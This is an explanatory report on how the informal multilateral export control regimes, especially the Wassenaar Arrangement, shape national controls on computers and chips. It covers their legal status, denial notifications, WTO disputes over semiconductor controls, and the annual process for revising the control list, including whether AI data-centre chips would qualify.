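# How Non-Binding Export Control Regimes Shape National Controls on Computing Hardware

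## Export controls and the four regimes

Export controls are national rules that require a government's permission before certain goods, software or technology leave the country. They cover weapons and also civilian products that an army could use, which for decades have included powerful computers and the chips inside them. Each government writes its own rules, but few draw up their lists of controlled products alone. In June 2026, Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, explained that members and many non-members use the lists agreed by four informal groups of states as their main reference. These groups, called the multilateral export control regimes, are the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the Australia Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Wassenaar Arrangement. None is based on a treaty, and all work by consensus, so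 any member can block a decision. Computing hardware falls mainly under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 Participating States (its term for members) and a small secretariat in Vienna.

### Licences and dual-use items

An export licence is a government's permission for an export that would be illegal without it. The exporter applies before shipping, and officials examine the deal. In *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a chapter in a World Trade Organization guide to export rules, the Wassenaar secretariat says officials may consider the destination country, the security situation in its region, the item's sensitivity, the credentials of the end user (whoever will finally have the item), and the buyer's declared use.

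A licensing requirement is much less restrictive than a ban. According to the Australia Group's *Background Paper*, participants refuse an export only when they have a particular concern that someone will divert it to chemical or biological weapons. A few items face much stricter controls. MTCR partners apply a "strong presumption of denial" to large missiles and rockets, and they ban the export of facilities for producing them.

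Sanctions differ from export controls. Bromley and Maletta explained that a sanction targets one state or end user to change its behaviour, whereas export controls traditionally apply to all recipients and serve non-proliferation and international security. They added that the goals of the two have become harder to tell apart. Since 2018, for example, the United States has used export controls to impose increasingly broad restrictions on advanced semiconductors bound for one country, China.

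A dual-use item is a good, a piece of software or a technology with both civilian and military uses. Read literally, this definition covers nearly everything an army buys, including boots and flour, so the regimes need a narrower test. The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use on one list and dual-use items on another. Before its participants add a dual-use item, they ask whether proliferators have sought it, whether governments can control it, and whether controlling it would be effective. They created the dual-use list in 1992 because a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons had run a secret weapons programme. It had done so largely by buying unlisted dual-use goods and using them to build the specialised equipment that the suppliers did control.

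Judgements about military value can also change. During 2025 the Wassenaar states removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems from their list because they concluded that these no longer had any military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

### Lists, end uses and end users

A company selling a server abroad may need a licence because of the machine itself, how the buyer plans to use it, or who the buyer is.

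A list control describes items by technical parameters, which for a computer means chiefly its speed. An item that meets the description is controlled even if the customer will use it only to forecast the weather. Exporters can usually classify a product from its data sheet, but the list control does not cover products just below the threshold.

End-use controls, which officials call catch-all controls, depend on what the buyer plans to do with an item. A server that is far too slow to be on the control list can still need a licence if the customer means to design missiles with it. MTCR partners agreed in 2003 that each of them must have catch-all controls for unlisted items that may be intended for use in delivering weapons of mass destruction. NSG participants adopted a similar provision for nuclear explosive activities at their 2004 plenary in Göteborg. These controls fill gaps in the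 lists, but they depend heavily on what an exporter or a licensing office can find out about a customer.

Under an end-user control, a government names particular companies or institutions and restricts exports to them. China has imposed such controls on European companies. It presented them as a response to arms sales to Taiwan, though Bromley and Maletta noted that the controls came one day after the European Union announced sanctions on Chinese companies accused of supplying Russia's military industry.

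The regimes mostly agree on lists of controlled items, with catch-all rules as a supplement. The agreed controls apply regardless of country. Each government decides licence applications itself and chooses which customers to name.

### The four regimes

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the oldest of the four. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, which showed that a country could misuse nuclear technology it had received for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier states, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year. The group now has 48 participating governments, including China, according to its own history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The group's guidelines cover nuclear material, reactors and the plants that enrich or reprocess fuel, along with dual-use goods that could help a weapons programme.

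The Australia Group deals with chemical and biological weapons. In early 1984, United Nations investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had obtained at least some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. Several countries responded with export controls, but these differed between countries, and buyers soon tried to get around them. The Australia Group's *History* traces the regime to Australia's proposal that these countries meet and harmonise their licensing. Fifteen of them met in Brussels in June 1985, together with the European Commission. Participants added biological agents in the early 1990s, and the group has grown to 42 countries plus the European Union.

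The G7 countries formed the MTCR in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Since 1992 it has also covered delivery systems for chemical and biological weapons. Its 35 partners focus on rockets and uncrewed aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. Their list also covers the components, materials and software used to make and operate missiles.

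The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, covers conventional arms and related dual-use items. Its Participating States keep a Munitions List with 22 main entries, from tanks to ammunition, and a List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies with more than 1,000 items. Category 3 of the dual-use list covers electronics, including chips, and Category 4 covers computers.

(The Wassenaar secretariat counts five regimes, because it includes the Zangger Committee, which major nuclear suppliers set up in 1971 to agree on the meaning of one article of the non-proliferation treaty. Its work overlaps closely with the NSG's, and it has no mandate for dual-use goods.)

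Computers and chips fall under Wassenaar mostly because of what each regime's list is for. The other three regimes cover items needed to make weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. A computer built for a missile can therefore fall under the MTCR list. A general-purpose processor is much harder to place on those regimes' lists, since it may serve a weapons laboratory, a radar designer, an intelligence service or a bank. The Wassenaar dual-use list can cover it because the test for inclusion is whether an item could help develop, produce, use or enhance military capabilities of any kind.

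United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to have domestic controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. A government that applies the NSG or MTCR list is therefore also helping to meet a binding duty, as both groups point out. The resolution does not cover conventional weapons, so it gives much weaker support to controls on computers whose main military use is conventional.

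### From CoCom to Wassenaar

Wassenaar took over much of its subject matter from the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies restricted trade with the Communist bloc during the Cold War. CoCom dated from 1949, and its 17 members by the end were all the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It had no treaty either, and its secretariat worked from an annex of the US embassy in Paris. But its consensus rule was far stronger than Wassenaar's because it applied to individual sales. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* explains that any member could veto another member's export of a controlled item, and that the United States was the most likely to do so.

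An embargo against the East made little sense once the Cold War was over. On 16 November 1993, in The Hague, CoCom's 17 members agreed to close it and replace it with a broader arrangement, temporarily called the "New Forum". They confirmed the decision in nearby Wassenaar in March 1994, and CoCom ceased to exist on 31 March.

No successor to CoCom was ready, so the participating states agreed to keep using its lists as the basis of their national controls, now applied globally, until they had settled on new ones. Six countries that had cooperated with CoCom from outside, including Sweden and Switzerland, joined the talks on a successor. Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, all former targets of the embargo, joined in September 1995.

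On 19 December 1995, 28 states announced the Wassenaar Arrangement in a declaration at the Peace Palace in The Hague. The first plenary, in April 1996, broke off without reaching consensus on every point. It resumed in July with 33 founding members and approved the founding document, the Initial Elements. The new lists took effect on 1 November 1996, according to the chronology in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015). For the 31 months before that, governments had continued to control exports using the lists of a committee that no longer existed. They could do so because the controls operated through national law, which remained in force.

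According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*, CoCom's atomic energy list passed to the NSG, and its munitions list passed to Wassenaar in a slightly different format. A narrower Wassenaar dual-use list replaced CoCom's industrial list.

Under Wassenaar, states can no longer veto other countries' sales. Each Participating State alone decides whether to approve or refuse an export, and the arrangement is not aimed at any named country. Adding items to the control lists still requires consensus, which has allowed Russia to block new entries in recent years.

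### Who is inside and who is outside

Nine states have joined since the founding: Croatia, Estonia, India, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Mexico, Slovenia and South Africa. India joined last, on 8 December 2017, and the group still had 42 members in December 2025. Its membership is much more mixed than CoCom's was. It includes most of Europe, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, a former CoCom member. Russia and Ukraine, both founders, still participate.

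The absences of China, Taiwan, Singapore and Israel matter more for computing hardware. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, is outside the regime that covers them. Singapore is a major hub for electronics trade, and Israel has a large chip-design industry. China applied to join in the 2000s, but members had doubts about its proliferation record and the application stalled. Bromley and Maletta have suggested reviewing the application, while conceding that this would be very hard in the present climate.

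Membership in one regime does not reliably predict membership in another. China belongs to the NSG but not to Wassenaar or the MTCR. India belongs to Wassenaar and the MTCR but not to the NSG, although it has declared that it will follow the NSG's guidelines. Israel has made the same declaration. A state can adopt a regime's list without having a say in its contents, as several states outside Wassenaar do.

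### A list that no exporter can break

The Wassenaar list is an agreement among governments and places no obligations on exporters, so a company cannot violate it. The secretariat calls the governments' decisions "politically binding", meaning that governments are expected to follow them but do not break international law if they fail to. The Arrangement has no formal mechanism for enforcing compliance.

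The regimes' controls become legally binding when members adopt them into law. The United States writes them into its own export control lists and regulations, and other members do the same, according to the US Defense Technology Security Administration's page *Multilateral Export Control and Non-Proliferation Regimes*. In September 2026 the European Commission updated the EU's list to match decisions that three of the regimes had taken in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). EU law requires authorisation to export anything on that list. A firm that ships a listed computer from Boston or Rotterdam without the required licence can therefore be prosecuted, even though the control originated in a commitment between governments in Vienna that no court could enforce.

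## What Wassenaar members promise, and why it is not a treaty

The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document, *Initial Elements* (1996), is only about five pages long, and the members have amended it several times. Most of its nine sections deal with the information that governments will give each other about arms, buyers and refused licences. A single sentence commits them to control the items on the lists, and an earlier one lets each government decide how to do so.

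### What the Initial Elements contain

In Section I, the states aim to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods, meaning build-ups that could upset a region's security, and they "will seek" to keep their own exports from contributing to them. They also agreed not to impede genuine civilian trade. The Arrangement names no target, but Section I also provides for closer cooperation against military buyers if a state's behaviour becomes "a cause for serious concern to the Participating States". In principle, members could use this provision to coordinate against a single country, but they would all have to share the concern, which is unlikely in a group that includes both Russia and Ukraine.

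Sections II and III contain the rules on licensing and on the lists. Under Sections IV to VI, members tell each other about risky buyers, procurement networks and weapons projects, including which technology a project still lacks. Every six months they also report their deliveries of major weapons to countries outside the group. Section VII provides for at least one meeting a year and requires consensus for every decision. Section VIII allows new members to join, also by consensus, and Section IX makes all information members exchange confidential.

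The dual-use list has two annexes, the Sensitive List and the shorter Very Sensitive List. Members promise "extreme vigilance" over items on the Very Sensitive List, but each applies its own conditions and criteria. In 1996 they postponed comparing these practices until "a later stage". They have since agreed on a best-practice document for such items, one of 25 guidance documents that the Wassenaar secretariat counted in 2022.

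### The promise to control and the right to decide

Participating States "will control all items" on the Munitions List and the dual-use list to prevent unauthorised transfers (clause III.1). But each state has "sole responsibility" for approving or refusing any transfer, and governments implement all measures "on the basis of national discretion" (clause II.3).

The two clauses are compatible if III.1 determines which exports need a licence and II.3 determines who decides whether to grant it. The secretariat takes roughly this view, saying that all members agree to control the listed items but that their laws and procedures differ. On this reading, a member would break its promise if it let listed computers leave without a licence, but it would not break III.1 if it required licences and granted every application, because every export it approved would be authorised. Granting every application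 would ignore the purposes in Section I, but there members promise only to "seek" a result.

A looser reading is also possible, because the discretion in II.3 extends to all measures, not only to individual licences. Russia and Ukraine take a position close to this reading in a footnote to III.1, printed in the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2015 compilation. They state that they view the dual-use list as a "reference list" for selecting goods that could help a country make or improve conventional weapons. A government that holds this view can treat the list as advice on what to control. Russia and Ukraine have therefore promised less than the other members, although they may control just as much in practice.

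France once took the same position. The Federation of American Scientists published an early copy of the document that names both France and Russia in the footnote. The members removed France's name at its request in December 2009. This made little practical difference, because EU law had for years required French exporters to obtain licences for the items on the list.

The Wassenaar states needed only a footnote to limit their promise. A state that joins a treaty can do something similar by entering a reservation, but other parties may object to it, and the law of treaties has rules on which reservations are valid.

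### When one member refuses and another sells

A buyer refused a licence in one country can try another. The Initial Elements address this through denial notifications, which are reports of refused licences.

Suppose a research institute in state C, which is outside the Arrangement, orders 20 units of listed equipment from a company in state A. On 10 March 2024, state A refuses the licence because it fears the units will end up with C's armed forces. If the equipment is on the Sensitive or Very Sensitive List, A must report the refusal to the other members individually, preferably within 30 days and no later than 9 May. The notice should name the institute and any intermediaries, and give the stated use and the reason for the refusal.

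The institute then places the same order with a company in state B. Officials in B have read A's notice, but they do not have to refuse the order. They examine the case and approve the sale on 1 September 2026. Because A refused an essentially identical transaction less than three years earlier, B must tell all other members about its approval within 60 days, by 31 October. By that date the equipment may already be in C. State A can complain through diplomatic channels, but it cannot stop the sale or have the licence revoked.

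Small changes to the facts would remove the duty to notify. If B had waited until April 2027, the three years would have run out. If the equipment were on the dual-use list but in neither annex, B would have nothing to report. A would then include its refusal only in twice-yearly totals, which give the destination, the item and the number of licences refused but not the customer's name, so officials in B might never learn that A had turned down the same institute. The rules also do not apply if the buyer is in a Participating State, or if A refused for reasons unrelated to the Arrangement's purposes.

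The Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group have a stronger rule. Their members have agreed to consult a state that refused a sale before they approve an essentially identical one, so that state can at least object before the decision is made. Under CoCom, that state could have vetoed the export.

Even the weaker Wassenaar rule puts some pressure on governments. An official who approves a sale that another member has refused knows that 41 other governments will hear about it. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this works, because the notifications are confidential and the Arrangement does not publish how often members make such sales.

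### What the document leaves out

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. Whether an agreement qualifies depends on whether the states meant to create legal obligations, not on its title. The best evidence of their intent is usually the wording. Treaties normally use "parties" and "shall", while Wassenaar's founding document uses "Participating States" and "will".

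The Initial Elements, Wassenaar's founding document, do not state outright that they are non-binding. A 1998 companion paper on arms build-ups carries a note that it is "of a non binding character", but the Initial Elements have no such note. They also do not contain the secretariat's phrase "politically binding".

The clauses missing from the document are also evidence that it is not a treaty. It has no provision for signature, ratification or withdrawal. In December 1995 the founding states agreed to submit it "to their respective Governments for approval", and no parliament had to consent. No clause gives anyone the right to inspect a member's licensing office or to check where exported goods ended up. Members have no court or panel to settle disagreements about what the text requires, and they face no penalties for breaking a promise. The document also has no procedure for expelling a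 member. Because every decision needs consensus, a state could block its own removal, which is a serious obstacle to proposals to expel Russia.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares Wassenaar with four treaty-based security agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear facilities and report violations to the UN Security Council. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can send inspectors to any member state, and its members suspended some of Syria's rights after Syria used chemical weapons and failed to cooperate. The paper describes Wassenaar's core powers as coordinating policies and sharing best practices.

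Their other cases show that a treaty does not guarantee enforcement. The Biological Weapons Convention is legally binding but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of it until defectors exposed the programme. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for inspections, but Russia halted them in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February.

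Wasil and colleagues also list Russia's blocking of Wassenaar list updates as non-compliance. This is doubtful, because the consensus requirement allows any member to withhold its agreement for any reason. Russia does not violate any clause by voting no, though it may well be defeating the purpose of the Arrangement.

### Why the founders did not write a treaty

The founding documents do not explain why the states chose not to write a treaty, so any account of their motives has to rely on what they did. CoCom was an obvious influence. Its members had managed without a treaty for 45 years, and they made up more than half of Wassenaar's founders. Their officials already had lists, working habits and national laws that suited an informal arrangement.

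Charles Lipson's *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) gives four general reasons why governments avoid treaties: they may want to avoid formal and visible pledges, escape ratification, keep an agreement easy to change, or conclude it quickly. Lipson wrote before Wassenaar existed, so Wassenaar's history is a fair test of his argument.

The wish to avoid publicity only partly explains why members chose not to make the arrangement a treaty. They keep their discussions and denial notifications secret, which protects intelligence about buyers and the business of their own exporters, but they publish the control lists and the Initial Elements. A treaty could also have kept the sensitive information secret, as the nuclear inspection system does with much of what its inspectors learn.

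A wish to avoid ratification better explains why the Arrangement is not a treaty. In the United States a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and ratification in all 33 countries would have taken years. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. The Wassenaar states, by contrast, began applying their new lists less than four months after reaching final agreement. Parliaments had passed the export control laws that governments used to apply the lists, but they did not have to vote on the Arrangement itself.

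Speed of negotiation is a weaker explanation for why the arrangement is not a treaty. Negotiators took more than two and a half years to agree on a five-page document after the decision to replace CoCom. The informal form saved time mainly after negotiations ended.

Members have benefited from being able to amend the arrangement easily. In December 2001, less than three months after the attacks of 11 September, they added a paragraph on keeping arms and dual-use goods from terrorists. A year later they lowered the size at which they report warship deliveries from 750 tonnes to 150. They made one change in 2004 by a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless a member objects by the deadline. They also revise the control lists every year, which would be impossible if each revision needed ratification.

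But a treaty can be flexible too. The parties to CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, can change its main lists of protected species by a two-thirds vote, and the changes take effect 90 days later for every party that does not enter a reservation. An export control treaty could have used the same method, so that no single member could block a new entry. Wassenaar's founders chose consensus instead, which suggests that they cared more about controlling their own trade than about changing the lists quickly.

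Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), give this motive more weight. They argue that binding rules carry "sovereignty costs", which are highest where an agreement touches national security, and that softer agreements help states with different interests to compromise. They also divide legalisation into three features: how strongly a rule obliges, how precisely it is drafted, and how far states delegate its interpretation and enforcement to someone else. Wassenaar combines weak obligation and almost no delegation with great precision. A government may treat the list as a mere reference, but many entries have exact numerical thresholds, so national lawmakers can copy them into law almost word for word.

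CoCom complicates the argument about sovereignty because it was just as informal, yet its members accepted vetoes on their individual sales. An informal agreement can therefore restrict states severely if they share an enemy and their most powerful ally insists. When Wassenaar was set up in 1996, Russia, the former adversary, joined it. Wassenaar inherited CoCom's informality, but its loose rules owe more to the end of the Cold War and a much more varied membership than to that informality.

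### Resolution 1540

An agreement that is not legally binding can still have legal effects beyond the national laws that adopt its list. Some international law refers to the regimes, and binding trade rules limit what a government may do when it cites them as justification.

Resolution 1540 binds every UN member because the Security Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace. Its main purpose is to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors such as terrorists. Paragraph 3 requires states to set up "appropriate effective" controls over related materials, including laws on export, transit and re-export, and penalties for violations.

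The resolution does not require states to use any particular control list, or any list at all. In paragraph 6 the Council only recognises that national control lists are useful and calls on states to develop them "when necessary". But the resolution defines "related materials" as materials, equipment and technology that are covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or national lists and could be used for such weapons or their delivery systems. The word "arrangements" plainly fits informal groups like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and a state that adopts their lists can cite them as evidence that it is meeting its obligations.

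A processor that could contribute to nuclear weapons design may fall within the resolution's scope. If the concern is that the same processor will improve an army's radar or drones, the only international commitment supporting a control on it is the political promise in the Initial Elements.

### What trade law allows

No treaty obliges Wassenaar members to restrict exports of ordinary dual-use goods, but the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) limits their freedom to do so. It binds almost all of them because they belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article XI prohibits restrictions on exports to other WTO members, including restrictions "made effective through" export licences. Article I requires each WTO member to treat trade with every other member as favourably as it treats trade with any other country.

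*Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) traces how these articles apply to security controls and finds that no panel has decided the question. Related rulings are awkward for licensing offices. In 1988 a panel found that Japan had broken Article XI through licensing practices that delayed semiconductor exports by up to three months. A later panel, in a case about Indian import restrictions, held that a licensing system is a restriction if officials have discretion to refuse, and Wassenaar's clause II.3 guarantees this kind of discretion.

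A government that breaches Article XI or Article I can rely on the security exceptions in Article XXI. These allow a member to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. Two of these could apply to chips. The first is trade in arms, or in other goods "for the purpose of supplying a military establishment", and the second is war or another "emergency in international relations". Article XXI also protects action that a state takes to meet its UN Charter duties to maintain peace and security. A state can use this exception to defend controls that Resolution 1540 requires, but not controls that only Wassenaar supports.

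CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises exporters on security controls, argued in 2019 that the four regimes and Resolution 1540 themselves fall under Article XXI, which might help a member government defend its controls. The argument treats four political arrangements like a binding resolution, and the WTO's own guidance does not support that. Jaffe pointed out that under this guidance members should notify and justify trade restrictions under a WTO provision even where another treaty, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, requires them. A state with only a political commitment can hardly expect easier treatment. Nor can it argue that Wassenaar required its controls, because the Initial Elements leave every licence to national discretion.

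Regime membership is more useful as evidence. Jaffe argued that coordinated export controls have existed for as long as the GATT and so enjoy a "long-standing presumption of legitimacy". WTO panels also check whether a government is invoking security in good faith and whether its measure could plausibly protect the interest it names. A government can show both more easily if 42 states with very different interests have agreed that the item it controls has military uses.

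The history of the GATT supports this view up to a point. In 1949, the year CoCom began, Czechoslovakia complained that US export licensing discriminated against Eastern Europe and warned that "practically everything" could count as war potential. The other members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, citing the security exceptions, and never examined whether the licensing broke Article I. Few governments brought similar complaints afterwards, so the legitimacy of export controls rests more on a lack of challenges than on any reasoned judgment.

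### Japan and South Korea

A dispute between two Wassenaar members came close to testing these arguments. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean companies needed to make chips and displays. Exporters now needed individual licences for shipments that a bulk licence had previously covered. Japan also removed South Korea from the group of trusted countries exempt from its catch-all controls. According to the Japan Institute of International Affairs paper *Research Group on Economy-Security Linkages #9* (2021), all three chemicals were on the Wassenaar or Australia Group lists.

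Both governments invoked the regimes. *Japan's Measures on Export Control to the Republic of Korea* records Japan's argument that its measures were consistent with international guidelines. The Associated Press (2019) reported that South Korea's trade minister, Yoo Myung-hee, told industry officials that the measures went against both WTO rules and the Wassenaar Arrangement. Japan had the better case under the text of the Initial Elements, which leaves licensing decisions to each state. Wassenaar also has no procedure for disputes, so South Korea could not have obtained a ruling on that point.

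South Korea could get a hearing at the WTO, and it filed a complaint there in September 2019, claiming breaches of Articles I and XI, among others. No panel ruled on the merits. In 2023, after talks between the two governments, Japan's trade ministry, METI, said that South Korea had improved its export control system and would withdraw the complaint, and Japan eased its licensing of the three chemicals.

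### China's complaint against the US chip controls

China brought a much larger case in December 2022, two months after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. In that dispute, DS615, it claims that the controls break Articles I and XI of the GATT and several other WTO rules. It accuses the United States of stretching the idea of national security to preserve a technological lead.

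China, which is not a member of Wassenaar, compared the US control list with the multilateral lists. It told the WTO that the US list had 2,800 items, while the international system covered about 1,800. It named Resolution 1540 and the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, among others, as sources for the lower figure. None of those named contains a list nearly that long, so the count presumably includes the regimes' lists.

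Membership of Wassenaar therefore gives the United States little help in this case and may weaken its position. Washington could defend a control on a listed item by pointing out that 41 other states agreed to list it. But it adopted the disputed chip controls on its own authority, and China can cite the difference between the US list and the shared lists as evidence that the US controls go too far. That difference proves less than China suggests, because the Initial Elements do not prevent members from controlling unlisted items, and an item may be missing from the shared lists only because one member blocked it.

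The United States has not relied on Wassenaar. It argues instead that the WTO has no authority to judge national security matters. María Pagán (2023), then US ambassador to the WTO, repeated this in a letter accepting Taiwan's request to join the consultations. WTO panels have rejected the argument several times since 2019. On 9 December 2022, three days before China filed its complaint, a panel ruled against US tariffs on steel and aluminium because the United States had not shown that an emergency in international relations existed.

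If a panel hears DS615, Jaffe expects the United States to do better with the exception for military supplies. Reports that the Chinese military has obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls would support that defence. The words "for the purpose of supplying a military establishment" make it difficult, because most buyers of advanced chips in China are commercial companies, and an army's ability to use a product does not show that a particular sale is meant for it. No panel has yet interpreted this exception. Jaffe considers the whole dispute a close call.

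China's complaint may never get a ruling. The US trade representative's page on the case, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists it as pending. Jaffe reported in April 2026, more than three years after China filed the complaint, that the case had still not reached a panel, although a complainant can normally request one after 60 days of consultations. China expanded the complaint as recently as January 2025, after a new round of US controls.

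Even if China won, the ruling might have little effect. A panel's ruling is not binding while an appeal is pending, and the losing side can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body. That body has no members because the United States blocks all appointments. Kanth (2026) reported in *WTO* that the United States blocked them for the 95th time on 24 February 2026. The United States also appealed to that body against a ruling on its clean energy tax credits, in another case that China had brought.

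## How an item gets onto the Wassenaar list

The Wassenaar members revise their control lists every year. The Initial Elements set out no procedure for this, and the members negotiate in private. *Revising Export Control Lists* (2018) draws on conversations with participants to give a detailed public account of the process as it ran around 2013.

### Where proposals come from

Only a government can submit a proposal, though the idea often starts elsewhere. Requests to remove an item often begin with companies that need a licence for something their foreign competitors can sell without one. New controls tend to come from defence ministries, which may find that no existing entry covers a new technology, and sometimes from intelligence agencies. Most proposals, however, would only change the wording of an existing entry, for example because a licensing officer has noticed that companies keep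 misreading it.

Governments usually consult their own industries first. The US Department of Commerce, for example, holds regular technical meetings where companies, academics and campaign groups can suggest changes. A delegation also has to think about companies in the other 41 countries, because another member is likely to object to a threshold that restricts its manufacturers but not those of the delegation's own country.

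The proposal form has 13 sections. The delegation gives the current and proposed text, justifies the change technically, and addresses most of the selection criteria agreed by members. It also lists which other entries would have to change and suggests a date for reviewing the new text. The justification for a new control usually describes a military danger. A 2007 proposal argued that fibre lasers had become small and efficient enough to run on batteries, so someone could build a portable weapon that dazzles people from hundreds of metres away or more.

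### From March to December

The delegation uploads its proposal to the Arrangement's secure network in early March. The secretariat then compiles the history of the relevant part of the list, including the reasons for earlier changes, and governments start working out their positions.

Most of the negotiation takes place in the Experts Group, which is made up of national specialists who deal with the lists. According to *Revising Export Control Lists*, the group holds two formal sessions of about two weeks each, one in spring or early summer and the other around September. Between sessions, delegates meet informally without the secretariat. The United States, Britain and Russia typically sent ten or more people to the formal sessions, Canada and Sweden sent one or two, and a few members rarely sent anyone. Company engineers may attend only as part of a national delegation, and they must represent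 their government's interests.

The experts settle some proposals quickly and send the harder ones to small technical working groups. At the end of the first session, they poll every state on every proposal. They then spend the summer looking for parameters that every state can accept.

Suppose a member proposes a control on data-centre chips above a certain speed. A second member might accept the idea but ask for a threshold twice as high, because one of its companies sells chips with speeds between the two limits. A third might want an exemption for chips designed for cars. If the experts reach a compromise in the autumn, they send the text to the Plenary, the annual meeting where members make their formal decisions.

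The Plenary usually lasts two days in early December, and it also has to approve the budget and any new policy documents. Most of the officials who attend took no part in the technical talks. They are there to give their governments' political approval or explain why they cannot. The experts try hard to resolve political problems before the Plenary.

Many proposals fail or have to wait. Philip Griffiths (2020), then head of the secretariat, reported in *Wassenaar Arrangement Updates* that members worked through some 288 papers in 2019 to consider 102 proposals, and agreed on about 52 per cent of them. That was before Russia's recent blocking began. The pandemic then interrupted the cycle. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) describes that year's Plenary as the first since 2019.

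### What one objection does

Members decide by consensus, so any one of the 42 can block a new entry. The objecting state does not have to show that the proposal fails the selection criteria, and it may have no complaint about the item itself. *Revising Export Control Lists* recounts that several states have vetoed every list change in a given year to make a wider political point. Russia was therefore not the first to use the lists in this way when it began blocking new entries in 2022.

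If someone in the Experts Group objects to a proposal, the experts can drop it or carry it over to the next year. By an unwritten rule, they can carry it over for up to three years, after which the sponsor has to withdraw and recast it.

A proposal uploaded in March 2027 could reach the list in December 2027 at the earliest, or in December 2029 if the experts needed all three years. Some governments apply the Wassenaar list directly, but others need almost a year to add a change to their own lists, so exporters in those countries might not face the new control until late 2030. Chip companies release new data-centre models every year or two, so the best chip of 2027 could be fairly ordinary by the time a threshold drafted to catch it takes effect. The three-year limit applies only to one version of a proposal, so an item that is repeatedly reworded and resubmitted can take longer.

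Removing an item from the list requires consensus, just as adding one does, so a single state can keep an old entry in place. This matters for computers because a fixed threshold covers more products every year as hardware gets faster. A state that blocks a higher threshold is in effect tightening the control, even though the text stays the same.

Members can soften this problem with a validity note, which gives a single entry an expiry date. They have used such notes when they had to change a text quickly and had no time to study the consequences. Three were in force in 2012, one of them on equipment for intercepting mobile phone calls. The control lapses unless members agree to renew it, so disagreement removes the entry instead of keeping it in place. A government with doubts about a new chip control might accept it with an expiry date, but its supporters could then lose the entry a few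 years later to a single objection.

WorldECR (2024) reported a Washington think tank's criticism that the Arrangement is slow because it needs unanimity and holds only one Plenary a year. A second Plenary would help when experts agree on a text in spring and then have to wait until December, but it would not stop a determined member from blocking the text.

### Would a data-centre chip qualify?

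In 1994, during the negotiations that led to the Arrangement, members agreed on the criteria for choosing dual-use items, which they amended in 2005. The main test, printed in the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2015 compilation, is whether an item is a "major or key" element in a country's own development, production, use or enhancement of military capabilities. A footnote ties those capabilities to the Munitions List. Members should also consider whether the item is available outside the group, whether they can control its export effectively, whether they can describe it clearly, and whether another regime already covers it.

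A government might want to list a processor designed for data centres that train and run AI models. It could point to drones and fire-control systems, both on the Munitions List, and argue that an army needs such chips to train the software that finds targets. An opponent would reply that the same chip also translates web pages, and that its military value depends on software and data that someone else has to supply. The criteria do not define "major or key". The argument for control is strongest for the fastest chips, which developers need in large numbers to train the most capable models, and it weakens steadily for slower ones.

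**Foreign availability** is one criterion for listing an item, because members that control something buyers can easily get elsewhere lose sales and gain little security. For an AI chip, the better test is whether a buyer could obtain an equivalent if every member refused to help. Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, which is not a member, so a literal reading of the criterion counts heavily against listing them. But many of those chips are American designs, and the factories depend on equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which are all members. China, also outside the group, makes its own AI chips, so availability depends on how good those are and how many it can produce, and both can change within the three years a proposal may spend under discussion.

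**Effective control.** Few companies design the most advanced chips, so their sales are easier to monitor than those of common components. But the chips are also small, valuable and easy to resell. In December 2025, the US Department of Justice announced that authorities had shut down a major China-linked network smuggling AI technology, according to the University of Liège's export control newsletter (2025). The case is evidence that governments can catch smugglers, but also that some smugglers consider the risk worth taking. Customers may also be able to rent computing time in another country instead of importing chips, which a list of controlled goods does little to prevent.

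To be listed, an item needs a clear specification with measurable limits. CoCom's 1954 list, by contrast, simply covered "Computors, electronic, other than office calculating machines". The Arrangement's drafting guidelines call for parameters that industry already knows and advise against controls that depend on how a buyer will use an item. Members therefore could not easily list "chips for training military AI". They would have to set numerical limits on features such as speed, and chip designers could then aim just below those limits.

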